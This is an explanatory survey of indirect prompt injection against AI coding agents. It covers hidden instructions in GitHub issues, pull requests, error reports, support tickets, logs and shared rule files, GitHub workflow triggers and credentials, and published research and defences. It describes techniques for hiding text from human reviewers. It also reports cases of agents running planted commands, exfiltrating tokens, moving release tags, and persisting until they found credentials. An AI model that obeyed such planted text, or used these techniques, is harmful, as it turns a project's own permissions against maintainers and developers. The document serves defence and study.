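# Attacks on AI coding agents through public text by outsiders with no access

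## Coding agents, public text and the attacker with no access

A coding agent is a large language model that reads a software project's material and uses tools to act on it. It may label bug reports, comment on proposed changes, run commands or write code. Many projects run such agents unattended, and much of what the agents read comes from strangers. An attacker can write instructions into a bug report or a proposed change, hoping the agent will follow them and use the project's own permissions against the project. The attacker needs no stolen password, and in most documented cases has only a free account on the site that hosts the project.

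Most of the public evidence comes from one such site, GitHub, but the weakness also exists elsewhere. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran eleven attack scenarios against real automated jobs in disposable repositories and found that two of the attacks also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face.

### How a project takes in outside text

A GitHub repository holds a project's files and their history, along with discussion threads called issues, where people report bugs or request features. According to GitHub's *Creating an issue*, anyone with read access to a repository can open an issue unless the administrators have turned issues off. Everyone can read a public repository, so outsiders can normally write to the people or AI agents that handle its bug reports.

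A pull request proposes changes to a repository's files. An outsider without write access first makes a fork, which GitHub's *About forks* defines as a connected copy of the repository that the copier owns. The outsider edits the fork and asks the original project to accept the edits. According to GitHub's *Creating a pull request from a fork*, write access to the branch the changes come from is enough to open a pull request in a public repository, and a fork's owner always has that access. The pull request includes the outsider's title and description and the contents of every file the outsider changed.

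Projects automate much of their response to all this. In GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, a file in the repository defines an automated job, called a workflow, and an event such as a new issue starts it. The workflow runs on a runner, normally a fresh virtual machine that GitHub supplies for that one run. GitHub lists labelling new issues as a standard use, so a stranger could start a job in someone else's project even before language models were involved, but that job followed a fixed script.

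The runner needs credentials to do anything useful. At the start of every job, GitHub creates a repository token, GITHUB_TOKEN, that lets the workflow act on the repository, for instance by posting a comment. The token works only for that repository and expires when the job ends, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own runners. A secret is a stored credential, such as the key to the project's account with a model provider or the token the project uses to publish releases. GitHub's *Secrets* explains that a workflow can read a secret only if the workflow's author explicitly includes it. GitHub also blanks out secrets in the job's log, but it does not guarantee this, because a program can alter the value before printing it. Microsoft adds that the runner may also receive cloud credentials and keys for other outside services, depending on the configuration.

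The repository token's short life offers limited protection, because an attacker who steers an agent uses the token while the job runs, when it is still valid. A copied provider key or publishing token keeps working after the runner is gone, until someone revokes it or it expires.

### Four kinds of agent

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) is a census of hidden text on GitHub addressed to AI systems. It sorts the agents by role, because an agent's role largely determines what it reads and what it can do.

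Triage agents read newly filed issues and label them, rank them or match them with duplicates. Filing an issue typically starts the workflow, so the agent may read a stranger's text before any person does. Review agents read pull requests, comment on them and, in some projects, approve them or request changes. When a pull request comes from a fork, the fork's owner controls all the code the agent reviews. Continuous integration agents run in the kind of workflows that build and test each change. They can run shell commands on the runner and access the workflow's environment, which often includes tokens and secrets.

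Agents in the remaining class write the code. Some work in the cloud once someone assigns them an issue. Others assist a developer in an editor, where they may fetch issues and comments on demand through a connector such as the Model Context Protocol. Nakibly and Babo reserve the name "coding agent" for this class, but they use it for all four in their paper's title. The wider sense suits the subject better because planted text can steer agents in any of the four classes.

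In practice, the classes overlap. Nakibly and Babo point out that an agent that labels issues needs to read issues and add labels, but does not need a token that can push code. Yet some triage agents also have a shell, which lets them do much of what a continuous integration agent can do while still reading issues that anyone can file.

These agents are now common. Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub in September 2026 and found roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, a ready-made component for running an agent inside a workflow. OpenAI's equivalent appeared in about 2,200 files and Google's in about 1,600. These counts don't show how many of the files allow a stranger to start the agent, and many may not.

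### Instructions inside the material

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may follow the instruction.

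This happens because the software around the model, known as the harness, combines the developer's instructions, the task, the relevant issue or pull request and the results of earlier tool calls into a single input. The model receives this input as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text, and predicts what comes next. Nothing in that procedure gives one part of the sequence more authority than another.

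David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor to a website types database commands into an ordinary form field. Developers can prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's input to the database so that it can never be interpreted as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to guarantee that they won't treat a piece of text as an instruction. Developers can mark outside text with tags and train a model to prioritise its operator's instructions. David C accepts that these measures make an attack harder, but regards them as adding a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has no such distinction built in, and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem.

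Isbarov and colleagues describe the leading models as increasingly resistant to instructions in the body of an issue or pull request. But this resistance is a tendency acquired in training, and no mechanism guarantees that a model that refuses once will refuse the next time. A model's response also depends heavily on how the harness presents the text. Isbarov and colleagues found that some harnesses load a configuration file from an outsider's pull request as an operator-level instruction, that is, as text from the project's owner. The model's training to defer to the owner then helps the attacker.

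Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that many people confuse it with jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into producing something embarrassing or forbidden. A developer who therefore thinks the worst outcome is a rude or dangerous answer will regard prompt injection as the model vendor's problem, even though an injected instruction turns the developer's own tools against the developer or the user.

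GitHub's *Script injections* describes ordinary script injection, in which a workflow pastes outside text, such as a pull request title, into a shell script, and the shell executes part of that text as code. This involves no model. In indirect prompt injection, the text remains plain language and takes effect only if a model reads it and acts on it.

### The attacker with no access

An attacker with no account on the hosting site can reach an agent only if another channel carries the attacker's text to it. The agent may fetch a web page or read comments in a third-party library's code. A service may also file issues on behalf of its users. In one small game project in Nakibly and Babo's census, a Discord bot turned players' requests into issues for an agent to implement.

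Anyone with a free account can also open issues, comment on them and send pull requests from forks. A past contributor is someone whose work is already in the repository. GitHub records this history as an "author association", which does not itself permit any change to the project, though a workflow can use it to filter whose events to act on. Write access does permit changes. In GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, it ranks above the read and triage roles and below the maintain and admin roles, and GitHub recommends it for people who actively push changes to the project.

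A zero-privilege attacker has no rights in the target project and has either no account or only a free one. Most documented cases require a free account, and the attacker need not be anonymous. Isbarov and colleagues assume a similar adversary, who cannot push to the main branch or read secrets and can only submit content through public interfaces.

Nakibly and Babo found 43 real attack attempts in hidden text in issues and pull requests, 29 of them from accounts with no association with the target project. Repository owners' accounts posted another 13, and 11 of these were bait issues that a single account posted in its own repositories to try to catch other people's agents. The remaining attempt came from an account that no longer exists. Few of the attackers seem to have opened an account for the purpose, although the attack doesn't require an old one. In the 35 cases where the author's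 account still existed, its median age at the time of the attack was 2.8 years.

An attack through a malicious README falls outside the definition. A README, the introductory file of a repository, can also carry instructions for agents, but the project's own maintainers write it and visitors' agents read it, so a malicious one is an attack by the project on its users. By contrast, anyone can write in issues and pull requests, and the maintainers' agents read them.

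### Six conditions for a successful attack

A zero-privilege attacker succeeds only if all of the following hold.

1. The attacker can write text in a place from which the agent takes its material.
2. The agent runs, either because the attacker's own action starts it or because someone else starts it later.
3. The text enters the model's context, the input that the harness assembles.
4. The model obeys the text.
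5. The agent holds a capability that is useful to the attacker, such as a secret, a shell or permission to change labels or code.
6. The result reaches the attacker through an exit channel (any route by which information leaves the agent's run, such as a public comment), or it changes something that the attacker wanted changed.

In an invented example, the maintainers of a small date-handling library use a workflow in which an agent labels each new issue and posts a short reply. A stranger with a free account reads the public workflow file and learns what tools the agent has. The stranger opens an issue with two believable paragraphs about a wrong time zone. Below them is a passage that GitHub does not display but keeps in the raw text, written to look like one more step in the agent's routine (1). The new issue starts the workflow, which does not check who opened it (2). The harness copies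 the title and raw body into the model's input, below the maintainers' instructions (3). The model treats the added step as part of the job (4). Because the maintainers gave the agent a shell and left the key to their model provider's account within its reach, the agent can carry out the step and obtain the key (5). It then labels the issue correctly and posts a reply ending in a line of supposed diagnostic details, which contains the key in an altered form. The stranger reads the reply, as any visitor can (6). A maintainer who glances at the thread sees a bug report, a sensible label and a slightly cluttered reply.

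This attack fails if any one of the six is missing. GitHub's *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026) announced a setting that would have kept the stranger from opening the issue, but it would also have shut out every honest user with a bug to report. Requiring a maintainer to approve each run would have kept the agent from starting until the maintainer approved it; Isbarov and colleagues note that approval restores the exposure. If the harness had removed undisplayed text, the passage would never have reached the model. An agent with no shell and no key within reach would have had nothing to steal, and one that could set labels but not post replies could not have handed the key over in a reply.

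Breaking one link stops this attack but may leave other paths through the same agent open, so a defender has to check for those as well. A stranger who cannot open issues may still be able to send a pull request, unless the project has restricted those too. A filter that deletes only hidden text will miss an instruction in plain view. If the agent cannot reply in public, the job's log may still be public.

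The model's obedience is a matter of probability, whereas the other five conditions depend mostly on settings and permissions, which either allow an action or do not. An attacker can usually try again after a failure. Suppose that a model or a filter defeats 95 per cent of attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Assuming independence probably overstates the attacker's chances, since a model that has resisted one wording is likely to resist close copies of it, though an attacker can also learn from each failure. The calculation helps explain why Willison calls 95 per cent a failing grade in web security, and why David C advises relying chiefly on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do.

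David C also endorses a principle, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Taken literally, this would rule out the triage agent, because a stranger may not label issues in someone else's project, so an agent that had read the stranger's issue could not label them either. The principle is more useful as a measure of risk, since an attacker gains more by steering an agent the further its permissions exceed those of the people whose text it reads.

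### The lethal trifecta

The best-known short statement of the danger is Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into fetching the private data and sending it out.

The trifecta condenses the chain of six conditions. Exposure to untrusted content means that the attacker can write text, the agent runs and the text enters its context. Access to private data is one of the capabilities that an attacker may find useful, and external communication is the exit channel. Willison more or less assumes that the model will obey. In a public repository anyone can read the code, so the private data are mostly the credentials on the runner. The agent's job often requires external communication, since an agent that answers issues must be able to post where strangers can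 read.

The trifecta describes theft, but an attacker may want something else. Of the 43 attacks in Nakibly and Babo's census, 19 were attempts to steal secrets, 16 to use the agent for a side job, and eight to forge its verdict, for instance by having a triage agent declare that an issue had passed its checks. Forging a verdict requires no private data and no message back to the attacker. In the invented case, the stranger could have asked only for the label that marks an issue as ready for an automatic fix, and left the rest to whichever workflow acts on that label. Isbarov and colleagues therefore overstate the trifecta's role when they call it the precondition for prompt injection attacks. In some of their own scenarios, the attacker only wants a reviewing agent to overlook a malicious change, and takes nothing out of the runner.

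Microsoft recommends a somewhat broader test, the "Agents Rule of Two", under which a workflow should never combine untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or secrets, and the power to change state or communicate externally. Because changing state counts, the rule covers an agent that does damage inside the repository without sending anything out. However, an agent that reads strangers' issues and sets labels, but has no access to secrets or sensitive systems, meets only two of the three conditions and passes the test. A stranger may still be able to make it set the wrong label, and the harm then depends on what the project allows a label to trigger.

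## Where an outsider can write text that an agent will read

An outsider's text can reach a coding agent in three ways. The harness may paste it into the prompt before the model starts work, the agent may fetch it with a tool while working, or the workflow may copy it onto the runner's disk in a file that the agent later opens or the harness loads automatically. The model receives pasted text on every run but receives fetched text only if the agent requests it. However, fetched text can come from places that people don't usually think of as part of the project, such as a customer's email.

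### Channels that take a free account

Issue bodies are the obvious place for an attack because triage agents read them first. Isbarov and colleagues describe workflows that copy the body of an issue or pull request word for word into the prompt, and they credit Daelman (2025) with showing that text in either place can hijack an agent in a GitHub workflow. In Nakibly and Babo's census, 39 of the 43 attacks were in issue bodies. The attackers typically put their instructions after a short bug report or typo fix, so that a maintainer who glanced at the issue would find nothing odd.

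An issue can also reach an agent that nobody set up to handle issues. Nakibly and Babo cite an earlier demonstration in which a malicious public issue led a developer's GitHub-connected assistant to leak private repositories. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* describes how an attacker could take over OpenAI's cloud coding agent and run arbitrary code, for example through an issue description. The attack works only if the user has turned on the agent's internet access, which OpenAI left off by default.

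A title can be enough for an attack, even though it is short and every visitor sees it. Nakibly and Babo cite attacks on workflows that ran Claude Code, Gemini CLI or GitHub's Copilot, in which the attackers needed nothing more than a pull request title or an issue comment to make the agent give up credentials.

A stranger can add text to a trusted person's thread by commenting on it. The agent may receive the comment when the comment triggers the workflow, or may fetch it later with the rest of the thread. Nakibly and Babo found no hidden attacks in comments, but this is weak evidence that attackers avoid them, because the comment data come from a public archive that in August 2026 held only about 2 per cent of the issue volume they recorded themselves.

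Some projects also have their agents leave notes in comments. For example, one agent posts a hidden marker to claim an issue, and the others read the thread and leave that issue alone. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that record an approval, a readiness to merge or a bypassed check. Anyone who can comment can type the same marker, and a forged one might work if the program or agent reading it doesn't check who wrote it. Nakibly and Babo did not audit those checks, and they saw no attack that copied a project's real markers.

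A pull request contains more kinds of text than an issue. Review agents normally get the title and description in the prompt. The fork's owner also chooses the branch name and writes the commit messages, the short notes that explain each saved change. An agent can read these by running Git on the runner or by calling a tool. Git doesn't allow spaces in branch names, so an attacker would have to join the words of an instruction with hyphens or similar characters. Isbarov and colleagues cite a survey by Liatrio Labs (2026) that lists commit messages among the places where an attacker can plant instructions, but that listing isn't evidence that any agent has obeyed them. For now, commit messages and branch names are best treated as hypothetical channels.

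The files in a fork pull request give an attacker the most room to write instructions, which can go in a code comment, a test or a documentation page. An agent may fetch the diff, which shows the changed lines, or the workflow may check out the proposed version, putting the outsider's files on the runner's disk. Isbarov and colleagues demonstrated the attack with configuration files, which agents load at start-up without having to choose to open them. Some harnesses give these files the authority of the project's owner. A maintainer can see an added configuration file in the diff, but an automated reviewer may have finished its run before the maintainer looks.

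An agent's tools determine what it can fetch, and the usual set is broad. *You Know What I Mean* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents can work out what a conversation refers to, gives its agent tools to read issues and their comments, pull requests with their diffs and reviews, commits, branches, releases and files. Outsiders can write much of this material in a public repository. The benchmark's agent can also run free-text searches over GitHub's index, and a coding agent with the same search tools could find a stranger's issue in a repository its users have never heard of.

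### Channels that need no account on the code host

Coding agents increasingly read text from outside the code host, such as error reports, customer complaints and server logs. An outsider needs no GitHub account to get text into these sources, and it reaches the agent through a system that developers tend to regard as internal.

#### Error reports

Sentry collects error reports from running applications, which send them with a key called a DSN. Sentry says this key is safe to include in a website's public code because it only allows its holder to submit reports. Anyone who reads the site's code can therefore report an error that never happened.

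Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack in which the company's researchers submitted a fake error report to Sentry. The report included a "Resolution" section that looked like Sentry's own repair advice and contained a command. When a developer asked an agent to fix the open errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's connector and ran the command on the developer's machine with the developer's privileges. The connector only retrieves data, so the attack also depended on the agent's separate access to a command line.

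Tenet Security says more than 100 agents acted on injected errors in controlled tests. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports Tenet's success rate as 85 per cent, names Claude Code, Cursor and Codex among the hijacked agents, and adds that agents ran the code even when told to ignore untrusted data. These figures all come from Tenet, which has a commercial interest in the problem. Tenet also counted 2,388 exposed organisations. An outsider needs only a public key to send a false report, but the attack also requires a developer who has connected an agent to Sentry and lets it run commands, so it would probably work at fewer organisations than that.

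According to The Next Web, Sentry acknowledged the weakness but made no fundamental fix, calling the problem "technically not defensible". It only added a filter for one particular payload string, which does little against an attacker who can reword the text. But Sentry has a point about the root cause, since a service that accepts error reports from anonymous visitors' browsers has no obvious way to tell a real crash from an invented one.

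#### Support tickets and emails

Many companies copy customer complaints from a support system such as Zendesk into Jira, the tracker where their developers keep their tasks. In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, a researcher connected the AI code editor Cursor to Jira and asked it to handle a malicious ticket. Cursor refused the first version, which asked openly for API keys. When the researcher replaced that term with a harmless noun, Cursor found an access token in the repository. It could send the token to the attacker's server in a web request or post it in a comment on the ticket. The comment is more convenient for an attacker who filed the ticket through a support system, because some companies copy replies back to the customer.

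This test used Cursor's auto-run mode, in which the agent acts without asking for approval at each step. In a second test, the researcher planted dummy cloud credentials outside the repository. Cursor rejected several attempts to obtain them but eventually found them, even though a setting meant to protect external files was on. The researcher had turned auto-run off as a precaution, so Cursor prepared to send the credentials out but did not send them.

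An attacker also has to find a company whose support mailbox opens Jira tickets automatically. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a summary of the same research for the Black Hat security conference, says the researchers found hundreds of such mailboxes with ordinary web searches. It also describes a recorded demonstration of the whole attack, in which a submitted support ticket becomes a Jira ticket that hijacks the editor. Cursor's makers called the problem a known issue and advised users to connect only to sources of trusted content. That advice is hard to apply to Jira, where a developer may not know which tickets began as a customer's email.

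Willison describes a similar proof of concept by Cato Networks against a connector from Atlassian, which makes Jira. An outsider filed a support ticket, an employee's AI tool processed it with the employee's privileges, and internal data ended up in the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

Support messages can also reach an agent directly from a database. The security firm General Analysis tested this with Supabase, a database platform. In Willison's (2025) account, a developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets, and one of them contains instructions to query the database. Cursor connects through a role exempt from row-level security, the rules that limit which rows each user may see, so it can read private tables and write their contents into the ticket. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* notes that the attacker uses only the public support form, through a role that can only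 create the attacker's own tickets and messages.

In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase accepts that such a set-up can leak data, but says that no customer has reported a leak through the connector. It also denies that the connector bypasses row-level security. It says the database still enforces its rules, but the connector may log in with a more privileged role, as it did here. This is a fair correction about where the fault lies, although the attacker gets the same data either way. Supabase had tried wrapping query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, and found that such measures reduced the risk without removing it. It now advises developers never to connect agents to production data.

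The Discord bot in Nakibly and Babo's census files players' requests as issues, and one player used it to attempt an attack. The player requested a new game command that would also award that player a million points, and asked the agent to keep the award secret during review. Nakibly and Babo point out that the attack needs no technical exploit, only an agent that treats a user's request as a specification.

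#### Logs

When a visitor's input causes an error, applications commonly write that input to their logs, where a debugging agent can read it. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested this channel with 32 malicious entries in logs and similar records on Amazon's cloud, many of them written like routine repair instructions. Shah gave eight models tools for reading the entries and running commands, and intercepted every command before it could take effect. When the prompt invited the models to investigate and fix problems, the share of trials in which a model's first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. When the prompt told the models to report their findings and execute nothing, most rates fell to zero or close to it, but Llama's was still 30 per cent.

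The Llama result partly reflects the model's general tendency to run commands, since it also issued dangerous ones in 44 per cent of trials on harmless control entries, some of which described repairs already completed. Shah placed the entries in the cloud account himself instead of sending them through a vulnerable application, so the experiment tested how models respond to a poisoned log but not whether a visitor could poison one. It is plausible that a visitor could, because applications routinely log bad input. Shah also notes that agents in real use may have fewer tools than his did.

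Malicious instructions in log entries can also evade prompt injection detectors. When Shah tested the 32 entries, Microsoft's detector flagged one and Google's flagged none, although both caught the same instructions without the surrounding log text. The entries included output from automated builds. In open projects, an outsider can influence this output by submitting a pull request from a fork, because the pull request can affect what its own tests print. An agent that reads the output to find out why a build failed may be reading the outsider's text.

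#### Web pages and shared files

Agents also look up documentation and other web pages, and anyone can publish a page. Isbarov and colleagues list fetched pages and the code comments of third-party libraries among the untrusted material that agents read, but describe no attack through either. They cite Greshake and colleagues (2023), who attacked Bing Chat and code-completion services by planting instructions in content those systems retrieved. It is reasonable to extrapolate from that work that a web page could steer an agent into acting against a repository, but Isbarov and colleagues report no test of this.

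The evidence is stronger for files that developers copy from the web into their projects. Public collections offer rule files, which tell a coding assistant how to behave in a project. Isbarov and colleagues cite AIShellJack, a test framework that planted 314 payloads in such files and got GitHub Copilot and Cursor to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of cases. The attacker needs no access to the project, but a developer has to add the file to it.

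### The attacker's own repository

An attacker can also publish a repository and wait for a developer to open it with an agent. Like a malicious README, this falls outside the strict definition of a zero-privilege attack. But the attacker still has no rights on the developer's machine, which may hold credentials for many other projects.

In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, written for 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security research programme, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated such an attack on Claude Code. They built a repository around an ordinary-looking deployment tool. The setup instructions were to install some packages and then run an initialisation command. If anyone tried to use the tool before initialising it, it stopped with an error message that named the missing command, as many legitimate programs do.

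The developer asked Claude Code only to get the project running. The agent installed the packages, tried the tool, got the error and ran the command named in the message. The command started a setup script that looked up a text record in the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses, and executed whatever the record contained. The attacker controlled the record and used it to open a remote session on the developer's machine with the developer's privileges. The attacker could then read every credential in the developer's environment. The developer saw two lines of output about a successful setup.

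This differs from planting an instruction in a bug report, because no text in the repository asked the agent to do anything unusual. The harmful commands were stored outside the repository, so neither a reviewer nor the agent could have found them by reading its files. The attacker could also change them at any time by editing the record, which would leave no trace in the project's history.

The setup script fetched text from an outside server and executed it, and a careful reader or a scanner looking for that pattern could flag it without knowing what the server would return. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore go too far when they say that the repository contained no malicious code and that no scanner would ever catch the attack. A person who followed the same instructions by hand would also have fallen victim. The agent makes the attack easier mainly because it carries out the steps itself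 and treats the error as a routine problem to solve. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* reports that 0DIN recommends that agents show what a command will execute at runtime and that developers treat setup scripts in unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code.

### Text that people cannot see

Maintainers and their agents often read different versions of the same issue. People write issues, comments and README files in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for formatting such as headings and links. GitHub shows people a web page made from the Markdown, with some of the text hidden. Most agents receive the original Markdown, including the hidden text.

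Nakibly and Babo describe four ways to exploit this difference:

- **HTML comments** are notes in a page's source that browsers do not display. GitHub never shows them on the page, but they remain in the raw text. Nearly all the AI-directed hidden text in the census took this form.
- **Invisible Unicode** consists of characters with no visible shape. One block of them can spell out an entire English message, while others can encode data or change the order in which a reader sees the letters. These characters stay hidden on GitHub and elsewhere.
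- **Page-coloured formulas** use the mathematical notation LaTeX to print text in the background colour, usually white. GitHub renders the formula, so the text is on the page but blends into it. White text would presumably show up for a reader who uses a dark theme.
- **CSS hiding** uses style instructions to make text vanish or shrink to nothing. GitHub removes these instructions, so the trick fails on its own pages. It can still work where another site or program displays the same README, such as a package registry, a documentation site or a preview in a code editor.

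An issue opened in July 2026 in the repository of Google's Gemini CLI shows how much the text a maintainer sees can differ from the raw text an agent reads. A maintainer saw a report that the program crashed when an API key contained special characters. The raw text also contained an HTML comment addressed to the project's deduplication agent, which looks for repeated reports. In the comment, the attacker invented a maintenance mode and instructed the agent to use its shell to store an encoded copy of the repository token under a name that resembled the agent's normal output. A later step that printed or posted that value would have leaked the token. Nakibly and Babo recorded this as an attempt, so it does not show that the agent obeyed.

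Hidden text is not suspicious in itself, since projects use HTML comments to keep guidance for contributors off the finished page, and automated tools store records in them. Even after filtering out common machine markers, Nakibly and Babo found hidden text in 3.4 per cent of the issues, pull requests and comments they scanned, and very little of it addressed an AI agent. Some contributors openly use hidden text to address agents. One pull request to a Python project contained a plan for AI agents under a heading that called it invisible to human reviewers.

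Some attackers also disguise their hidden text to get it past filters. In one repository, an attacker filed the same hidden request twice and scrambled the characters the second time. Attackers can also leave their text visible. Anyone who opened the error report could see the fake Sentry advice, and it worked because it looked like it belonged there.

### The channels compared

| Channel | Access needed | Usual reader | Visible to a human? | Demonstrated or only possible |
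|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue or pull request title | Free account | Maintainers; triage and review agents | Yes | Demonstrated with pull request titles |
| Issue body | Free account | Maintainers; triage agents; developers' assistants | Not if hidden | Demonstrated; most attempts in the census |
| Comment | Free account | People and agents following the thread | Not if hidden | Demonstrated; forged project markers only possible |
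| Pull request description | Free account | Maintainers; review agents | Not if hidden | Demonstrated |
| Branch name | Free account and a fork | Maintainers; agents that list branches or run Git | Yes | Only possible |
| Commit message | Free account and a fork | Maintainers; agents that read the history | Yes, if someone opens the commit | Only possible |
| File in a fork pull request | Free account and a fork | Maintainers; review and continuous integration agents | Yes in the diff, except invisible Unicode | Demonstrated with configuration files |
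| Sentry error report | Key published in a website's code | Developers and their assistants | Yes, but looks like Sentry's advice | Demonstrated by Tenet Security |
| Support ticket or email copied into Jira | An email address | Support staff; developers' assistants | Yes, though possibly encoded | Demonstrated by Zenity Labs |
| Support message in a database | Public support form | Support staff; developers' assistants | Yes | Demonstrated in a test set-up |
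| Request relayed by a chat bot | Account on the chat service | Project owner's coding agent | Not on GitHub's page in the known case | Attempted |
| Log entry | Ability to cause an error | Operations staff; debugging agents | Yes, in the log | Demonstrated with entries that Shah planted himself |
| Web page or online documentation | Any website | Agents that look things up | Not if hidden | Only possible for attacks on a repository |
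| Shared rule file | A place in a public collection | Coding assistants of those who adopt it | Yes, except invisible Unicode | Demonstrated |
| Attacker's own repository | Free account and a visitor | Visitors' coding assistants | Setup script yes, fetched commands no | Demonstrated by Hall and Engelbrecht |

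## What makes the agent run on an outsider's text

In an unattended workflow, the attacker can often cause the event that starts the agent. In other cases, a developer starts the agent on an ordinary task without knowing that the material includes a stranger's text. A project can check who caused an event before it lets the agent run, but that check doesn't help when a legitimate developer starts the run.

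### Events and the credentials that come with them

The event that starts a workflow largely determines which credentials the run can receive. In the table below, "secrets" means those the workflow's author chose to include.

| Event | How an outsider can cause it | Credentials available | Approval by a maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `issues` | By opening an issue | Repository token and secrets | Not covered by the fork approval rules |
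| `issue_comment` | By commenting on an issue or pull request | Repository token and secrets | Not covered by the fork approval rules |
| `pull_request` | By opening or updating a pull request from a fork | Read-only token, no other secrets | Required for some or all outsiders, depending on settings |
| `pull_request_target` | By opening or updating a pull request from a fork | Repository token, possibly with write access, and secrets | Not required, but GitHub plans to block the event by default |
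| `workflow_run` | Indirectly, when an earlier workflow that the outsider started reaches the right stage | Repository token and secrets | The earlier workflow may need it |
| `workflow_dispatch` | Not possible, because starting a workflow by hand takes write access | Repository token and secrets | Not applicable |

The two pull request events differ because GitHub takes the workflow file from different places, as GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains. For `pull_request`, GitHub uses the version in the merge commit, a trial merge of the proposed change into the project. A fork's owner controls that commit and could rewrite the workflow, so GitHub makes the token read-only and withholds the other secrets. For `pull_request_target`, GitHub uses the version in the project's default branch. An outsider cannot change that version, so GitHub considers it safe to provide secrets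 and a token that can write.

That safety disappears if the workflow downloads the fork's code and runs it, for example to test it. Attackers have used this mistake, known as a "pwn request", in several supply-chain compromises. GitHub tells workflow authors to make sure that the fork's code is "only ever inspected as data and never executed". This advice is not enough for a coding agent, because indirect prompt injection only requires the agent to read the malicious text. A `pull_request_target` workflow can follow GitHub's rule and still pass an outsider's text to a model with access to a write token.

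A review agent needs its model provider's key, which a fork's `pull_request` run does not get. This gives projects a practical reason to use the riskier `pull_request_target` event. Isbarov and colleagues had to switch Google's Gemini workflow to it for this reason, an option that Google documents with a security warning. They left the Claude and Codex review workflows on `pull_request`. In a public repository, GitHub would not give those workflows the provider key for a pull request from a fork, so it is unclear how they would call the model on a real outsider's pull request without a configuration change.

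In a private repository, an administrator can choose to send write tokens and secrets to workflows started by fork pull requests, according to RunsOn, a company that sells runners for GitHub Actions. Pull requests from a branch inside the project get the usual credentials anyway, because the people who open them already have write access.

Sources disagree about whether an outsider can start a workflow that has access to secrets by commenting on individual lines of a pull request. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, an undated study by a cloud security company, lists the event for these comments among those that anyone can trigger and that run with secrets. GitHub's documentation says that GitHub restricts this event in the same way as `pull_request`. Both may be right about different cases. GitHub justifies the restriction on the grounds that a fork's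 owner controls the code, which doesn't apply when a stranger comments on a pull request that a maintainer opened from the project's own branch.

GitHub has no restricted version of the event that starts a workflow when someone opens an issue. It designed its precautions for code that an outsider might get a runner to execute, and a bug report contains no code for the workflow to run. A stranger who opens an issue can therefore start a job with more credentials than a stranger who sends a pull request under the ordinary event. According to Wiz, anyone can also start a workflow with access to secrets by opening a discussion or commenting on one.

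### A build-log attack that worked only for the owner

Build logs looked like a promising route for an outsider. Isbarov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suggest attacks, and they tried this route after it proposed an attack chain against a workflow that repairs failed builds. The workflow starts through `workflow_run`, downloads the failed job's logs and passes them unaltered to Claude. It also instructs Claude to carry out any deployment steps the logs mention.

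The attack added a test whose failure message contained a false deployment step. The step was to move a release tag, the label that identifies a published version, to a commit nobody had reviewed. Anyone whose software relied on that tag would have received the altered code. When Isbarov and colleagues ran the attack from the repository owner's account, Claude moved the tag in all five runs.

The workflow never ran the agent when the triggering run came from an outsider's fork. The job's condition checked the event's list of associated pull requests, which GitHub leaves empty for runs from forks. The model never received the attacker's text, so better wording could not have helped. Isbarov and colleagues dropped the attack from their results because only someone with push access could carry it out.

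This protection came from one condition in one workflow, and its author may not have intended it as a security measure. The maintainers of another project could identify the pull request differently and remove the protection without noticing. GitHub warns in its documentation that a `workflow_run` job should treat files from earlier workflows as untrusted, because their contents can come from a fork. The result is also a reason to be cautious about demonstrations that researchers run from an owner's account, since researchers simulating this attack would have counted it as a serious vulnerability.

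### Approval rules and the changes of 2026

GitHub (2021) began requiring someone with write access to approve workflow runs on pull requests from first-time contributors. Projects can now choose which outsiders need approval. GitHub deletes runs that have waited for approval for more than 30 days (*Approving workflow runs from forks*).

The approval rule leaves large gaps for AI agents. According to the research note *how workflow run approvals work*, GitHub introduced it mainly to stop people from mining cryptocurrency on its runners, and `pull_request_target` workflows run regardless of the approval setting. The note also found that pull request reviews can sometimes escape the rule. The rule covers pull requests, so a new issue can still start a triage agent. Approval therefore applies most reliably to `pull_request`, where an outsider's run has the fewest credentials to steal.

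GitHub made several changes in 2026 that narrow these gaps. In March, it announced plans for rules that an organisation could apply to all its repositories at once. Actor rules would specify who may trigger workflows, and event rules would specify which events may trigger them. In June, GitHub described the resulting "workflow execution protections" and noted that a central rule can stop a run even if a workflow file is misconfigured. An organisation could use such a rule to ban `pull_request_target` everywhere, or to keep untrusted accounts from starting any workflow.

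Also in June, GitHub changed the standard component that workflows use to download a repository's files. The new version does not fetch a fork's proposed code in a `pull_request_target` workflow unless the workflow's author turns the protection off. Socket, a software security company, reported that GitHub would extend the change to older supported versions on 16 July, but projects pinned to an exact version would need to upgrade it themselves.

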